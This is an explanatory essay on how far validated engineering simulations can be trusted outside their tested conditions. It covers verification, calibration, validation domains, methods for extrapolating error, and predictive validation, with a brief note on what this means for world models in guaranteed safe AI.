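# Extrapolating beyond validated conditions: how far simulation credibility reaches, from engineering models to world models for AI safety

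## What validating a simulation establishes

A computer simulation solves equations that describe a physical system and returns numbers such as a temperature, a stress or a time to failure. Engineers use simulations to design aircraft, reactors and valves, partly because a calculation costs less than building and breaking the real thing, and partly because some conditions are impossible to test. Before relying on a simulation, they normally compare its outputs with experiments. Those experiments cover only some conditions, and engineers have no settled way of deciding how much the comparison supports the simulation's outputs in the others.

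Suppose an engineer tests a metal part at room temperature, 400 and 800 degrees Fahrenheit, and the simulated result is close to the measured one each time. Gregory Westwater, of Emerson Automation Solutions, uses these temperatures in NAFEMS's *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), a conversation between two members of that engineering-simulation association, and asks whether the tests cover everything in between. If a customer then wants to use the part at 1,200 degrees, the program will run as readily as it does at 600 and give its answer to as many decimal places. But at 1,200 degrees the metal may creep, or slowly deform under a steady load. If the equations leave out creep, the three tests may not have revealed the omission, so the engineer needs some further reason to believe the answer.

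### Verification, validation and calibration

A wrong answer at 1,200 degrees might come from the program rather than the physics. The equations in most engineering simulations have no exact solution that anyone can write down, so the program divides space and time into small pieces and solves an approximate version. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) lists five main sources of error: pieces of space that are too coarse, time steps that are too long, repeated calculations that stop too early, rounding, and programming mistakes. In code verification, engineers look for faults in the program and its algorithms, mostly by running it on problems whose answers they know. In solution verification, they estimate the numerical error in a single calculation whose right answer they don't know, for instance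 by refining the grid and seeing how much the result changes.

In formal methods, a branch of computer science, "verification" means a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property relative to a stated model. Code and solution verification normally involves no such proof, and in 2003 Oberkampf and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever produce one for a computational physics code. They compared verifying such a code to preparing a legal case, because engineers collect documented evidence that the code has no apparent faults.

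Even a flawless solution of the equations doesn't show that they describe the real part, so validation compares the simulation with experiments. Oberkampf and colleagues adopt the US Department of Defense's definition of validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". People disagree about what the last phrase covers. According to Oberkampf and colleagues, many in the defence community take validation to include deciding whether the model is adequate for its application. They themselves limit validation to measuring the difference between computation and experiment, after which somebody must judge separately whether that difference is small enough. Twenty years later, Oberkampf told Westwater in the NAFEMS conversation that validation is "not a statement of good, bad, or adequate".

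The difference between "validated" and "within 4 per cent of the measured stress at 800 degrees" matters when the simulation is used at 1,200 degrees. The second description reports a test result and stays true however the simulation is later used, whereas "validated" sounds like a property that the simulation has everywhere. The US National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) includes a tolerance, set by the intended use, in its definition of validation, but also concludes that nobody can justify simply declaring a model "validated". It calls for a statement that names the accuracy, the conditions and the quantity of interest, meaning the particular output on which a decision depends. For the metal part, that output might be the peak stress at one weld, which a simulation can get wrong even if it reproduces the part's average temperature very well.

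Engineers also often use experimental data to calibrate a model, adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit the data. Calibration is often unavoidable. In NAFEMS's *Model Calibration and Model Validation* (2023), Oberkampf gives the example of a bolted joint, whose stiffness and damping exist only while the joint is assembled. Engineers can't measure these properties on the separate parts, so they vibrate the whole structure and infer the values that best reproduce its motion. Oberkampf accepts this, but objects to retuning a property such as Young's modulus, the stiffness of the material itself, which can be measured separately in a laboratory. Oberkampf also insists on fresh data for validation, because a model looks better than it is when compared with the data used to tune it.

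Westwater describes nearly making this mistake when predicting the temperature of a sensitive device at the far end of a hot structure. At least three heat-transfer coefficients were uncertain, and by adjusting them Westwater could match the measured temperature at the device exactly. The team had placed temperature sensors along the whole structure, so Westwater could tune for the best fit everywhere instead. With enough adjustable numbers, a model with wrong equations can match the data because its errors cancel, and there is no reason to expect them to keep cancelling at a different temperature. Oberkampf and colleagues therefore doubt that a calibrated fit gives even a starting point for prediction far from the tests, and they want models that get the right answers for the right reasons.

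Uncertainty quantification means putting a justified range around a prediction. The National Research Council traces the uncertainty to poorly known inputs, differences between the model and reality, too few runs of the model, and numerical and coding errors. Sometimes the range is easy to establish. In a set of forecasts for Norman, Oklahoma, 90 per cent of actual daily high temperatures fell within 6 degrees Fahrenheit of the National Weather Service's forecast for the next day. Predicting that tomorrow's high would match today's needed a range of 14 degrees to capture the same share. Anyone can calculate these ranges without knowing how the forecasts are made, by comparing past forecasts with the actual weather. The part at 1,200 degrees has no such record, so the engineer has to worry about model-form uncertainty, which comes from a model's assumptions and omissions. The Council calls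 dealing with it the most difficult part of the whole enterprise.

### The validation domain and the application domain

Each experiment is a point in a space whose axes are the many input conditions, such as temperature, load, dimensions and material properties. The validation domain is the region that these points span. According to NAFEMS's summary of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standards, any calculation outside this domain is extrapolation, and engineers must add uncertainty to the result or run new experiments before they trust it.

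Even inside the validated region, a simulation's accuracy is not guaranteed. To predict the part's behaviour at 600 degrees from tests at 400 and 800, the engineer runs the simulation at 600 and assumes that its error there resembles its error at the neighbouring tests, rather than interpolating between the measurements themselves. In the NAFEMS conversation, Oberkampf warns against going further and treating the error as constant. An engineer who checks a model at five points will find five different accuracies, because every model contains approximations that hold better under some conditions than others. For example, a theory of small deformations works for a lightly loaded beam but fails for a badly bent one. The engineer can estimate the error at 600 degrees by fitting a surface to the measured errors, or add a safety margin if time is short. The measurements are imperfect too. Westwater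 recalls cases where simulation and test agreed within 5 per cent at eight conditions but differed by 15 per cent at another, until repeat tests at that condition resolved the discrepancy.

The boundary of the domain also depends on which variables the engineer thought to include. In an example from the National Research Council, experimenters time a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball falling from heights of up to 60 metres, and use the times to calibrate a model with gravity and air resistance. They then want to predict the drop time of a softball from 100 metres, which is outside the tested range. On a chart of radius against density, the softball sits inside the triangle formed by the other three balls, so a prediction for 40 metres seems safe, but the chart omits surface smoothness, which also differs between the balls and affects air resistance. The Council said in 2012 that a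 rigorous definition of "near" the tested conditions remained an unsolved problem.

The application domain is the region of conditions in which engineers will actually use the predictions. Oberkampf and colleagues describe three ways in which it can lie relative to the validation domain:

| Position of the application domain | Their examples | The metal part |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the validation domain | Most modern engineering design | Service between 100 and 700 degrees |
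| Partly overlapping it | Crashes of new car structures; probes entering another planet's atmosphere; new deep-water oil platforms | Service from a cold start up to 1,200 degrees |
| Wholly outside it | Nuclear reactors during failures; nuclear-waste repositories | Continuous service at 1,200 degrees |

When the domains do not overlap, they argue, the main uncertainty comes from not knowing which physical processes are at work, and random variation between parts matters less. Repeating the test at 400 degrees a hundred times would give a precise estimate of the random variation but do almost nothing to reduce the uncertainty about the processes.

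Their 2003 judgement that most engineering falls in the first row deserves some caution, because Oberkampf remarks in the NAFEMS conversation that engineers make large extrapolations much more often than they think. The softball example suggests one way this could happen. A design can fall outside the domain on an axis that nobody wrote down, even if it is inside the domain on all the listed ones.

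### Four kinds of extrapolation

Extrapolating often means giving the same model of the same kind of object new input values, such as a temperature of 1,200 degrees instead of 800, or a drop of 100 metres instead of 60. Engineers predicting how materials age may have to extrapolate orders of magnitude beyond the validation domain, according to *Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance* (2012). They cannot wait decades for a result, so they may speed up the ageing, for example by changing the temperature. They then need a model to predict from those results how the material will age at the slower rates of ordinary service.

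A change of scale raises a different difficulty, because an effect too small to notice in a scale model can dominate in the full-size structure. Doubling every dimension of an object multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight, so heat generated throughout the volume has relatively less surface through which to escape, even though the material is the same. Oberkampf and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes assess a model only against subscale physical versions of the system. Their example is the catastrophic failure of a full-size reactor containment building, which nobody can ever test.

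An engineer can extrapolate without leaving the validation domain, which describes inputs, by predicting a quantity that the experiments did not measure. For example, sensors may record a part's surface temperature when the decision depends on the stress inside a weld. The National Research Council notes that in complex applications the quantity of interest is often difficult or even impossible to observe directly in experiments. Good agreement on surface temperature supports a prediction of internal stress only if the equations linking the two are right, and the temperature readings may hardly test those equations.

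The last kind of inference goes from tested parts to an untested whole. Experiments on complete systems are expensive and sometimes impossible, so engineers test in tiers, starting with single physical effects and moving on to simple combinations and then subsystems. Oberkampf and colleagues think the inference from one tier to the next can be very strong for simple physics, such as smooth flow or the motion of rigid bodies, but is commonly very weak for fracture or for turbulent flow with chemical reactions. Tests on the parts provide little evidence about processes that arise only when the parts interact.

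Small uncertainties about components can add up to a much larger uncertainty about the system, even if joining the components creates no new way to fail. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that has 15 components and fails if any one of them fails. If each component's failure probability is somewhere between 0.002 and 0.007, the system's failure probability is anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.10.

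Real projects combine these kinds of extrapolation. Simulating a severe accident in a full-size reactor involves extreme inputs, a large scale, quantities that nobody has measured, and a complete system that nobody has tested.

### Origins in the weapons laboratories

Specialists in fluid dynamics, operations research and reactor safety had worked on the credibility of simulations for years, but much of the modern practice took shape in the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which lost their main experiment, the explosive test, in the 1990s. In *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016) recount that the United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear explosive tests during the Cold War, at its height about one a week. President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium in 1992, President Clinton extended it, and by 2016 the country had not tested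 another weapon. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) traces the replacement for testing, the Stockpile Stewardship Program, to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1994. Reis, then an assistant secretary of energy, chaired the group that planned how to base confidence on validated simulation instead of explosive tests. The planners estimated that they had ten years to make computers 10,000 times faster than the best then available.

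The laboratories needed rules for deciding when to believe what those computers produced. In *General Concepts for Experimental Validation of ASCI Code Applications*, Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf (2002) set out a procedure for Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the weapons. They write that the conditions that matter for the stockpile will typically lie outside the region covered by experiments, so analysts must infer the simulation's error there. They add that most fields had never had to extrapolate when being wrong would have such serious consequences. The exceptions they name are reactor safety and nuclear-waste disposal, where regulators had already made analysts address this problem.

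Plutonium, for example, had been made for barely 50 years when the programme began, and scientists knew little about how it ages. After studying naturally and artificially aged samples, the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories estimated in 2006 that the plutonium cores of most weapon types would last at least 85 years. Yet Reis and colleagues acknowledged ten years later that nobody had complete data on aged plutonium under the conditions that high explosives create inside a weapon.

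Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to prove an AI system safe relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The engineer's question about the part at 1,200 degrees applies here too, because the proof can be no more reliable than the world model is in the conditions where people use the system.

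## The view that accuracy claims weaken outside the tested conditions

A cautious engineer would answer that the three tests measured the simulation's error at three temperatures, and nobody has measured it at 1,200 degrees. On this view, a claim of accuracy describes how the simulation performed under the tested conditions, and it gives less support to predictions the further they are from those conditions.

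### Why a good fit gives only partial support

The best-known argument for this caution comes from the earth sciences. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) object to scientists applying the word "verified" to models that inform public decisions, such as where to bury radioactive waste. They take "verified" to mean shown to be true, and argue that nobody can show this for any model of a natural system.

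Oreskes and colleagues argue partly from logic. Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding that person at home the next day doesn't show that it is raining, because there could be another reason for staying in. Similarly, a correct model would match the data, but so might an incorrect one whose errors cancel. From this they conclude that data can confirm a model only by degrees, although the philosopher Wendy Parker has since argued that evidence confirms a model's adequacy for a purpose and not the model itself.

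The logical point applies to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues accept. It therefore counts against a prediction at 600 degrees as much as one at 1,200, and can't justify the cautious view by itself. Their remarks about the future are more relevant to extrapolation. An input error that barely affects a model's fit to a few decades of records can produce a large error over the much longer life of a waste site. The system can also change in ways the records don't show.

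Hydrologists had tested this by comparing old groundwater predictions with what happened. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such studies, in which no model had predicted accurately. Models that matched past data well often predicted very poorly, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because they had not foreseen a change in it, for example in the climate. In several cases, they had calibrated the model on a record too short to include the full range of natural conditions. Five studies of one kind of model are a small sample, and engineers know the inside of a valve much better than hydrologists know an aquifer. Still, these models failed in the way one would expect from the argument.

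Modellers often try to guard against this by tuning a model on half of the data and testing it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues reply that the model usually does poorly on the test and the modellers then tune it again, which makes the second half of the data part of the calibration.

A group at Sandia National Laboratories assessing the proposed nuclear-waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had argued that testing a model under conditions irrelevant to the regulations wastes money and can lead people to reject an adequate model. Oreskes and colleagues answer that success under very different conditions supports the model's basic picture of the system, and that failure shows where the picture stops working. Their answer is better for extrapolation, because repeating a familiar test can hardly expose a missing process.

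### Assumptions that fail without warning

Engineers can make the same case on practical grounds. A simplification that held in every test may fail outside the tested conditions without any visible change in the simulation's output.

NASA's handbook for modellers (2026) gives an example. Programs that calculate airflow often treat air as a perfect gas, which is a good approximation below the speed of sound and somewhat above it. But gases don't behave this way in the intense heat around a spacecraft entering a planet's atmosphere. A hundred successful comparisons with low-speed wind tunnel tests would not reveal the problem, because the approximation is good in all of them.

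Fitted curves can also fail without warning. In *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions*, Romero fits a straight line to measurements of an aluminium alloy's specific heat, the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. The line follows the data reasonably well over several hundred degrees. Extended down to absolute zero, it gives 675 joules, although the specific heat of a solid falls to zero there. Extended upwards, it continues unchanged past the alloy's melting point. The scatter of the points around the line does not reveal either failure.

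Romero, who worked at Sandia, suggests judging a model by how often engineers must recalibrate it as conditions change, compared with how far they want to extrapolate. A model that needs a new value of thermal conductivity every hundred degrees deserves less trust 400 degrees away from the tested conditions than one that needs no adjustment. But Romero knew of no method for measuring that rate. The uncertainty in extrapolating comes mainly from the model's assumptions, not from the program that solves its equations. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) hold that engineers can verify codes and solutions with a high degree of confidence, and they call validation the major bottleneck.

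### Why testing everywhere is impossible

Testing the product under all the conditions in which it will operate would remedy this, but Roy and Oberkampf (2012) say in *Validation* that covering the whole space of inputs is generally too expensive and may be impossible. With one input, such as temperature, a handful of tests might be enough. With 20 inputs, testing only the high and low value of each, in every combination, takes 2^20 (1,048,576) experiments. At one a day, they would take nearly 2,900 years, and they would include no intermediate values. Adding one middle value for each input raises the count to 3^20, about 3.5 billion.

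Varying one input at a time from a central condition takes fewer experiments, only 41 for 20 inputs. With two inputs, these tests span a diamond that fills half of the square of possible conditions, and with three they span a sixth of the cube. With 20, they span less than one part in a billion billion of the whole. Almost any combination a customer might choose is then outside the validation domain, even though every input is within its own tested range.

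The problem shrinks if only a few inputs matter. Testing every combination of high and low values for five important inputs takes 32 experiments, which many projects could afford. To find out which inputs matter, engineers use sensitivity analysis, varying each input in the simulation and seeing how much the output changes. Under NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), engineers may infer from a negligible change in the simulation that the real system is insensitive to the input too, but only to the extent that they have validated the model. For example, a simulation that leaves out creep will hardly respond to how long a load stays on the metal, so engineers relying on it would dismiss an input that matters a great deal at 1,200 degrees.

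### Extrapolating the error as well as the prediction

Engineers who can't test a model under every condition might still estimate how its error changes between and beyond the tests. Roy and Oberkampf (2011) set out a procedure for this in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*. They agree with the cautious view that anyone predicting beyond the validation conditions must give up the idea of assessing the model's accuracy there. But the engineer can use the pattern of errors in the tests to estimate how large the error might be, and widen the prediction's uncertainty range to match.

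They treat random variation differently from ignorance. A quantity that varies from run to run gets a probability distribution. A quantity that the engineer simply doesn't know gets a range, with no value in it considered more likely than another. Running the simulation many times over both produces a band of possible distributions for the output, called a probability box. The engineer then takes four steps:

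1. **Measure the error at each tested condition.** The engineer plots the cumulative distribution of the simulated results, a curve that shows what fraction of them fall at or below each value, and plots the same curve for the measurements. The area between the two curves is the area validation metric, *d* = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *S*(*x*)| d*x*, where *F* is the simulated curve and *S* the measured one. It comes in the units of the output itself, such as degrees, and the engineer can calculate it from very few measurements.
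2. **Fit a curve to the error.** A regression line through the values of *d* describes how the error changes across the tested conditions.
3. **Extend the line to the new condition.** The engineer reads off the expected error there and calculates a prediction interval, the range that should contain the error found in one further test, usually with 95 per cent confidence. The top of this interval becomes the estimate of model-form uncertainty.
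4. **Widen the prediction.** The engineer adds this estimate, together with an allowance for numerical error, to both sides of the probability box.

For a straight line, the prediction interval extends above and below the expected error by

*P* = *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*N* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

*N* is the number of tested conditions, the *xᵢ* are those conditions, *x̄* is their average and *x* is the new condition. *s* is the scatter of the errors around the line, and *t* is a factor that grows as the number of tests falls. The last term under the root widens the interval as the new condition moves away from *x̄*.

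Roy and Oberkampf illustrate the procedure with a wind tunnel designed to blow air at eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it expands, and below 80 kelvin it can condense and damage the object being tested. The engineers want 95 per cent confidence that the air will stay at or above 80 kelvin at a supply pressure of 20 megapascals. A single simulation run gives 85.3 kelvin, which looks safe.

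Two of the inputs are uncertain. The temperature of the supply air varies randomly around 1,200 kelvin, with a standard deviation of 40 kelvin. Nobody knows whether the layer of slow air along the tunnel wall is smooth or turbulent, so the effective radius of the test section could be anything from 0.13 to 0.14 metres. Roy and Oberkampf run the simulation for 100 random temperatures at each of ten radii.

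They then imagine validation experiments at 7, 10 and 12 megapascals, creating synthetic "measurements" by adding an assumed bias and some random error to the simulation's own results. At 10 megapascals, the ten measurements average 82.4 kelvin, about 3 kelvin colder than the simulation, and the area between the curves is 2.89 kelvin. The areas at 7 and 12 megapascals are 3.1 and 2.8 kelvin. A line fitted to the three areas, 3.518 − 0.0608 times the pressure, falls to 2.30 kelvin at 20 megapascals. The areas lie within about 0.02 kelvin of the line, but with so few points *t* is 12.71, and the interval extends 0.97 kelvin each way. The estimated model-form uncertainty is therefore 2.30 + 0.97 = 3.27 kelvin, and Roy and Oberkampf add 0.86 kelvin for numerical error.

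They report with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of the air falling below 80 kelvin is between zero and 25 per cent. If they had counted only the random variation in the supply temperature, their estimate would have been about 3 per cent. The tunnel fails the requirement, and they recommend heating the supply air further.

### How far to trust the extrapolated error

The 3.27 kelvin figure is itself extrapolated from a fitted curve, well outside the data. Roy and Oberkampf say that engineers can choose another kind of curve if the data justify it, but three points are too few to make that choice. A parabola passes exactly through all three. The table compares the parabola with the straight line at 20 megapascals and also at 40, which their example doesn't cover.

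| Supply pressure (megapascals) | Error in the synthetic tests (kelvin) | Straight line | Top of the line's 95 per cent interval | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.10 | 3.09 | – | 3.10 |
| 10 | 2.89 | 2.91 | – | 2.89 |
| 12 | 2.80 | 2.79 | – | 2.80 |
| 20 | none | 2.30 | 3.27 | 2.84 |
| 40 | none | 1.09 | 3.75 | 5.74 |

At 20 megapascals, the parabola stays inside the line's 95 per cent interval, so the choice of curve matters little. At 40 megapascals, the parabola gives an error far above the interval. The interval accounts for scatter around a straight line but not for the possibility that the error follows some other curve.

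A change of physical regime is more serious. The three tests use pressures low enough to keep the layer of air along the wall smooth, but at 20 megapascals it may be turbulent. Roy and Oberkampf foresee this and allow for it in the range of radii, but their estimate of model-form uncertainty still comes entirely from smooth flow. It would be 3.27 kelvin even if the simulation were badly wrong about turbulent flow in other ways. If engineers do not foresee a change of regime, neither the input ranges nor the fitted error will account for it. For example, a line fitted to the errors at room temperature, 400 and 800 degrees would give the same margin at 1,200 whether or not the metal creeps.

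Roy and Oberkampf also acknowledge that their procedure doesn't apply when the tests measured something other than the quantity of interest, or when most of the data come from distantly related systems, such as separate components of a system that wasn't tested as a whole. The procedure therefore covers extrapolation to new input values, but not the other kinds of extrapolation that complex projects need.

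Their 2012 article adds a second example, in which the error in a nozzle's thrust grows with pressure. The errors range from 23 to 28.8 newtons in tests at up to 3 megapascals, and the procedure gives an allowance of 45.3 newtons at 6 megapascals. Because the experiments in both examples are hypothetical, they illustrate the arithmetic but cannot show how often the widened range would contain the true value in a real extrapolation.

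### What practitioners do instead of refusing

Practising engineers reply that they can rarely refuse to extrapolate. NASA, in its handbook, expects engineers to extrapolate in exploration and research. According to Roy and Oberkampf, engineers facing untested conditions have usually ignored the model's error or calibrated it away. In his talk *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering* (2007), Oberkampf urged simulation specialists to extrapolate the observed error along with the model, and to start stressing the uncertainty that extrapolation adds. Even a rough allowance for error improves on the usual practice, because it shows the decision-maker how wrong the model has already been.

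Romero concedes more to the cautious view, accepting that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of an extrapolated prediction or of its uncertainty range. Romero still thinks engineers should make the best estimates they can, and wants them to carry the uncertainty of the validation experiments into every later prediction. Otherwise, sloppy experiments would make models easier to validate, since a model's results can more easily fall within wide error bars than narrow ones. By this standard, Romero had seen perhaps hundreds of unjustified claims that a prediction came from a "validated model".

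The practitioners are right that a wide range is better than a bare number, provided that people read the range as an estimate. But "95 per cent confidence" sounds as if it is based on a track record, as it would be for the weather forecasts in Norman, Oklahoma. The wind tunnel figure depends on a straight line through three points. A manager who took that figure at face value might be worse informed than one who was told that nobody had tested the tunnel at that pressure.

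Current standards rely mainly on disclosure, apart from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' rule about added uncertainty or new experiments. Under NASA's standard, revised in 2024, engineers must either keep to a model's permitted uses and the domains in which they have validated it and checked its solutions, or attach a warning to the model and its results. The warning must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. When they report to decision-makers, they must give the uncertainty as a number, describe it in words, or state clearly that they have no estimate.

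NASA does not prescribe a method for calculating the uncertainty. It has engineers grade the evidence for a simulation from 0 to 4. The top grade requires validation tests that cover all of the real system's operating conditions, but NASA sets no minimum grade. In its handbook, NASA advises engineers to run further validation tests at every opportunity, and lets them expand the validation domain if later operating data confirm a prediction.

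The weapons laboratories reached a similar position after spending millions of dollars on the problem from 1998 onwards. McNamara, Trucano and Backus write in *Verification and validation as applied epistemology* that the laboratories have no answer, only "a process" and a lot of politics. Such a process can stop people from hiding an extrapolation, but it can't supply the missing evidence. In NASA's warning, the engineer with the metal part could name temperature as the exceeded limit and 400 degrees as the extent. But the engineer couldn't describe the consequences without knowing how the metal creeps, and the three tests provide no information about that.

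## The view that trusted physical theory justifies extrapolation

The engineer with the metal part can rely on more than three tests, because the simulation also contains Newton's laws and the conservation of energy. Physicists have checked these laws in many other settings, and they hold at 1,200 degrees just as they do at 400. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014), Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues argue that reliable theory can justify extrapolation, as long as engineers use the less reliable rules needed to make predictions from it only within the conditions where those rules have been tested. They call their procedure predictive validation.

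### Reliable equations and embedded models

Conservation laws alone are rarely enough to predict anything. To calculate how a loaded part bends, a program balances the forces at every point inside it. Those forces depend on the stress, and Newton's laws don't determine how much stress a given steel develops when it stretches. The engineer has to add a rule, for example that stress is proportional to strain (the fraction by which the metal stretches), and fit the constant in that rule to laboratory data. Oliver and colleagues call such a rule an embedded model. Friction laws, reaction rates and formulas for viscosity play the same role in other simulations.

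They write the reliable theory as

*R*(*u*, *τ*; *r*) = 0

Here *u* is the state of the system, such as the displacement of every point, and *r* is the scenario, such as the shape of the part and the load on it. *τ* is whatever the theory needs but can't supply, in this case the stress. The embedded model fills the gap with an approximation:

*τ* ≈ *τₘ*(*u*; *s*, *θ*)

*θ* stands for the constants that engineers fit to data, and *s* for the conditions that matter to the embedded model itself.

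The case for extrapolation depends on the difference between *r* and *s*. For a building, *r* includes the layout of the structure and the loads on it. For the rule that relates stress to strain, *s* includes only local conditions, such as the strain and temperature at one point in one beam. The steel in a building unlike any that exists may still stretch no further than samples have stretched in the laboratory. An engineer can check this by finding the largest strain anywhere in the simulated structure. If it lies within the tested range, the simulation as a whole extrapolates but the embedded model does not.

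For the part at 1,200 degrees, this reasoning leads to the same conclusion as the cautious view, because the rule for stress would be 400 degrees outside its tested range. But it allows a cheaper remedy than testing the finished part. The engineer could hold small samples of the metal at 1,200 degrees under a steady load, measure how they creep, and add a creep law to the simulation. The theory would then let the simulation apply that law to parts of any shape. This matters most for structures like reactor containment buildings, which engineers can't test to failure, though they can test samples of the steel and concrete.

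As with the softball, the check can miss a condition that nobody listed, such as the time under load. Oliver and colleagues say that for many embedded models nobody has yet worked out the right list of conditions.

### Placing the error term inside the model

An embedded model is imperfect even within its tested range, so engineers need some way to represent its error. Many follow the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, who in 2001 proposed adding an error term to the simulation's output. For a measured quantity *y*, this gives

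*y* = *Y*(*u*, *τₘ*; *r*) + *δ_y*

where *Y* calculates the measured quantity from the simulation and *δ_y* makes up the difference from the data. A quantity of interest *q* that nobody can measure would need an error term of its own, *δ_q*. But there are no data to fit *δ_q* or to test it. Suppose the simulated surface of a hot part is 5 degrees cooler than the sensors show. The engineer can add 5 degrees to later predictions of surface temperature, but this doesn't help in deciding how many megapascals to add to the stress inside a weld.

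Oliver and colleagues instead put the error term, *εₘ*, into the embedded model, where the error arises. The same term then enters all three calculations:

*R*(*u*, *τₘ* + *εₘ*; *r*) = 0

*y* = *Y*(*u*, *τₘ* + *εₘ*; *r*)

*q* = *Q*(*u*, *τₘ* + *εₘ*; *r*)

If the engineer thinks the 5 degrees come from a poor rule for how the metal conducts heat, they can look for the range of conductivities that would explain the sensor readings and run the simulation across that range. Every run conserves energy and gives both a surface temperature and a weld stress, so the surface data constrain the stress. This approach covers cases where the tests measured something other than the quantity of interest, which Roy and Oberkampf exclude from their own procedure.

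But the engineer must know which rule is at fault. If the 5 degrees come from poor contact between two components, a wider range of conductivities may reproduce the surface temperatures and still give the wrong stress.

Recent work has made embedded error terms more flexible and has exposed some of their limits. *Embedded Model Form Uncertainty Quantification with Measurement Noise for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2024) traces how the uncertainty spreads to quantities of interest, and notes that the method can predict only responses that the model can produce. For example, if a model assumes that metal springs back completely after unloading, it will never predict creep, however uncertain an engineer makes the stiffness.

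Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes*, let the embedded error vary across space and time. They represent it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, usually chosen so that nearby points have similar values. Because such a curve can imitate a change in the model's ordinary parameters, they add a mathematical condition that keeps the two apart. Beyond the data, their predictions return to the range the model gave before calibration. This is a sensible default, but the width of that range comes from the engineer's initial assumptions, not from any test. They use a version of the Gaussian process that builds each curve from a limited number of simpler ones, and they warn that its uncertainty collapses far from the data, where it should be widest.

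### Calibration, validation and predictive assessment

Predictive validation has three steps. In calibration, engineers fit the constants *θ* and the size of the error term, which depends on further constants *α*. Oliver and colleagues use Bayes' theorem:

*p*(*θ*, *α* | data) ∝ *p*(*θ*, *α*) × *L*(*θ*, *α*; data)

The first factor on the right is the prior, what the engineers believed before seeing the data. The second is the likelihood, the probability of the data if those values were correct. Multiplying them gives the posterior, a distribution that favours values which were plausible beforehand and fit the data.

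In validation, engineers ask whether each measurement is a plausible result of the calibrated model, given all its uncertainties. Oliver and colleagues give each measurement a credibility, *γ*, which is roughly the probability, according to the model, of a result at least as surprising as the one observed. If the predictions follow a bell curve, a measurement two standard deviations from the centre has a credibility of about 0.05, and one nearly five standard deviations away, about one in a million. They suggest treating measurements with a credibility below 0.05 or 0.01 as implausible. They apply the test to the calibration data as well as to new data, because even the best fit may be a poor one.

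A model can pass this test just because its predictions are very uncertain, since a wide enough range makes any measurement plausible. So the engineers must separately check whether the range is narrow enough to be useful for their decision.

In predictive assessment, the engineers look for problems that the first two steps may have missed. They check whether the prediction is sensitive to anything the tests barely constrained, and whether any embedded model is being used outside its range. Suppose a prediction depends heavily on a constant that the experiments provide no information about. This does no harm if the constant is the speed of light, but if it is the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction, nobody should rely on the prediction. Oliver and colleagues offer no general recipe for this step because it depends on knowing how each embedded model works.

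### The spring, the mass and the damper

They illustrate the procedure with a mass on a spring, slowed by a damper like the one in a car's suspension. Newton's second law is the reliable theory:

*m* · *a* = *f_s* + *f_d*

Here *m* is the mass, *a* is its acceleration, and *f_s* and *f_d* are the forces from the spring and the damper. In the usual linear embedded models, the spring pulls back with a force of *k* times the displacement, and the damper resists with a force of *c* times the speed. Someone pulls the mass 4 units to one side and lets go. The engineers have eight position readings for a mass of 1 and eight for a mass of 2, with a typical measurement error of 0.01. They want the maximum speed of a mass of 5, so they must extrapolate both to a new mass and to a quantity they haven't measured.

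Oliver and colleagues generated the readings from a more complicated system that the imaginary engineers don't know about, in which the fluid in the damper warms as it absorbs energy, and *c* falls as the fluid warms. At the starting temperature of 20 units *c* is 1, and at 25 units it is 0.82. What the engineers can conclude depends on how much they know about this effect of temperature.

**The engineers assume the model is perfect.** They treat *k* and *c* as fixed but unknown numbers and calibrate them on the readings for a mass of 1. The fit looks good, and the stiffness comes out at about 2.95, close to the true value of 3. But several of the readings used in the fit, including those at times 2, 6 and 8, have credibilities of about 10⁻⁶ or less. The misfits are small, but measurement error can't explain them, so the assumption of a perfect model must be false. Because the engineers can't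 explain the errors at a mass of 1, they have no way to estimate them at a mass of 5.

**The engineers know the damper model is wrong, but not why.** They could let *c* vary randomly and fit the amount of variation needed to cover the data. Oliver and colleagues reject extrapolation in this case regardless of how the fit turns out, because without an idea of the cause, the engineers can't tell whether *c* would vary more or less with a heavier mass.

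They notice that the damper gets warm and can now form a hypothesis. A heavier mass on the same spring moves more slowly and delivers energy to the damper at a lower rate, so the fluid should stay cooler and *c* should vary less. If so, a range wide enough for a mass of 1 will be more than wide enough for a mass of 5.

The engineers use the same random *c* as in the previous case, calibrated on the mass of 1. Every reading for that mass has a credibility of at least about 0.4, and the readings for a mass of 2, which they left out of the fit, are similarly plausible. To test the hypothesis, they recalibrate the model using only the readings for a mass of 2. The standard deviation of *c* falls from 0.041 to 0.023, as the hypothesis implies. They then predict the maximum speed for a mass of 5, and the true value lies well within the predicted range.

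The table also lists the linear model's maximum speeds for *k* = 2.95 and *c* = 0.8, the values from the first fit.

| Mass | Readings | Fitted standard deviation of *c* | Maximum speed in the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.041 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.023 | 3.8 |
| 5 | none | – | 2.6 |

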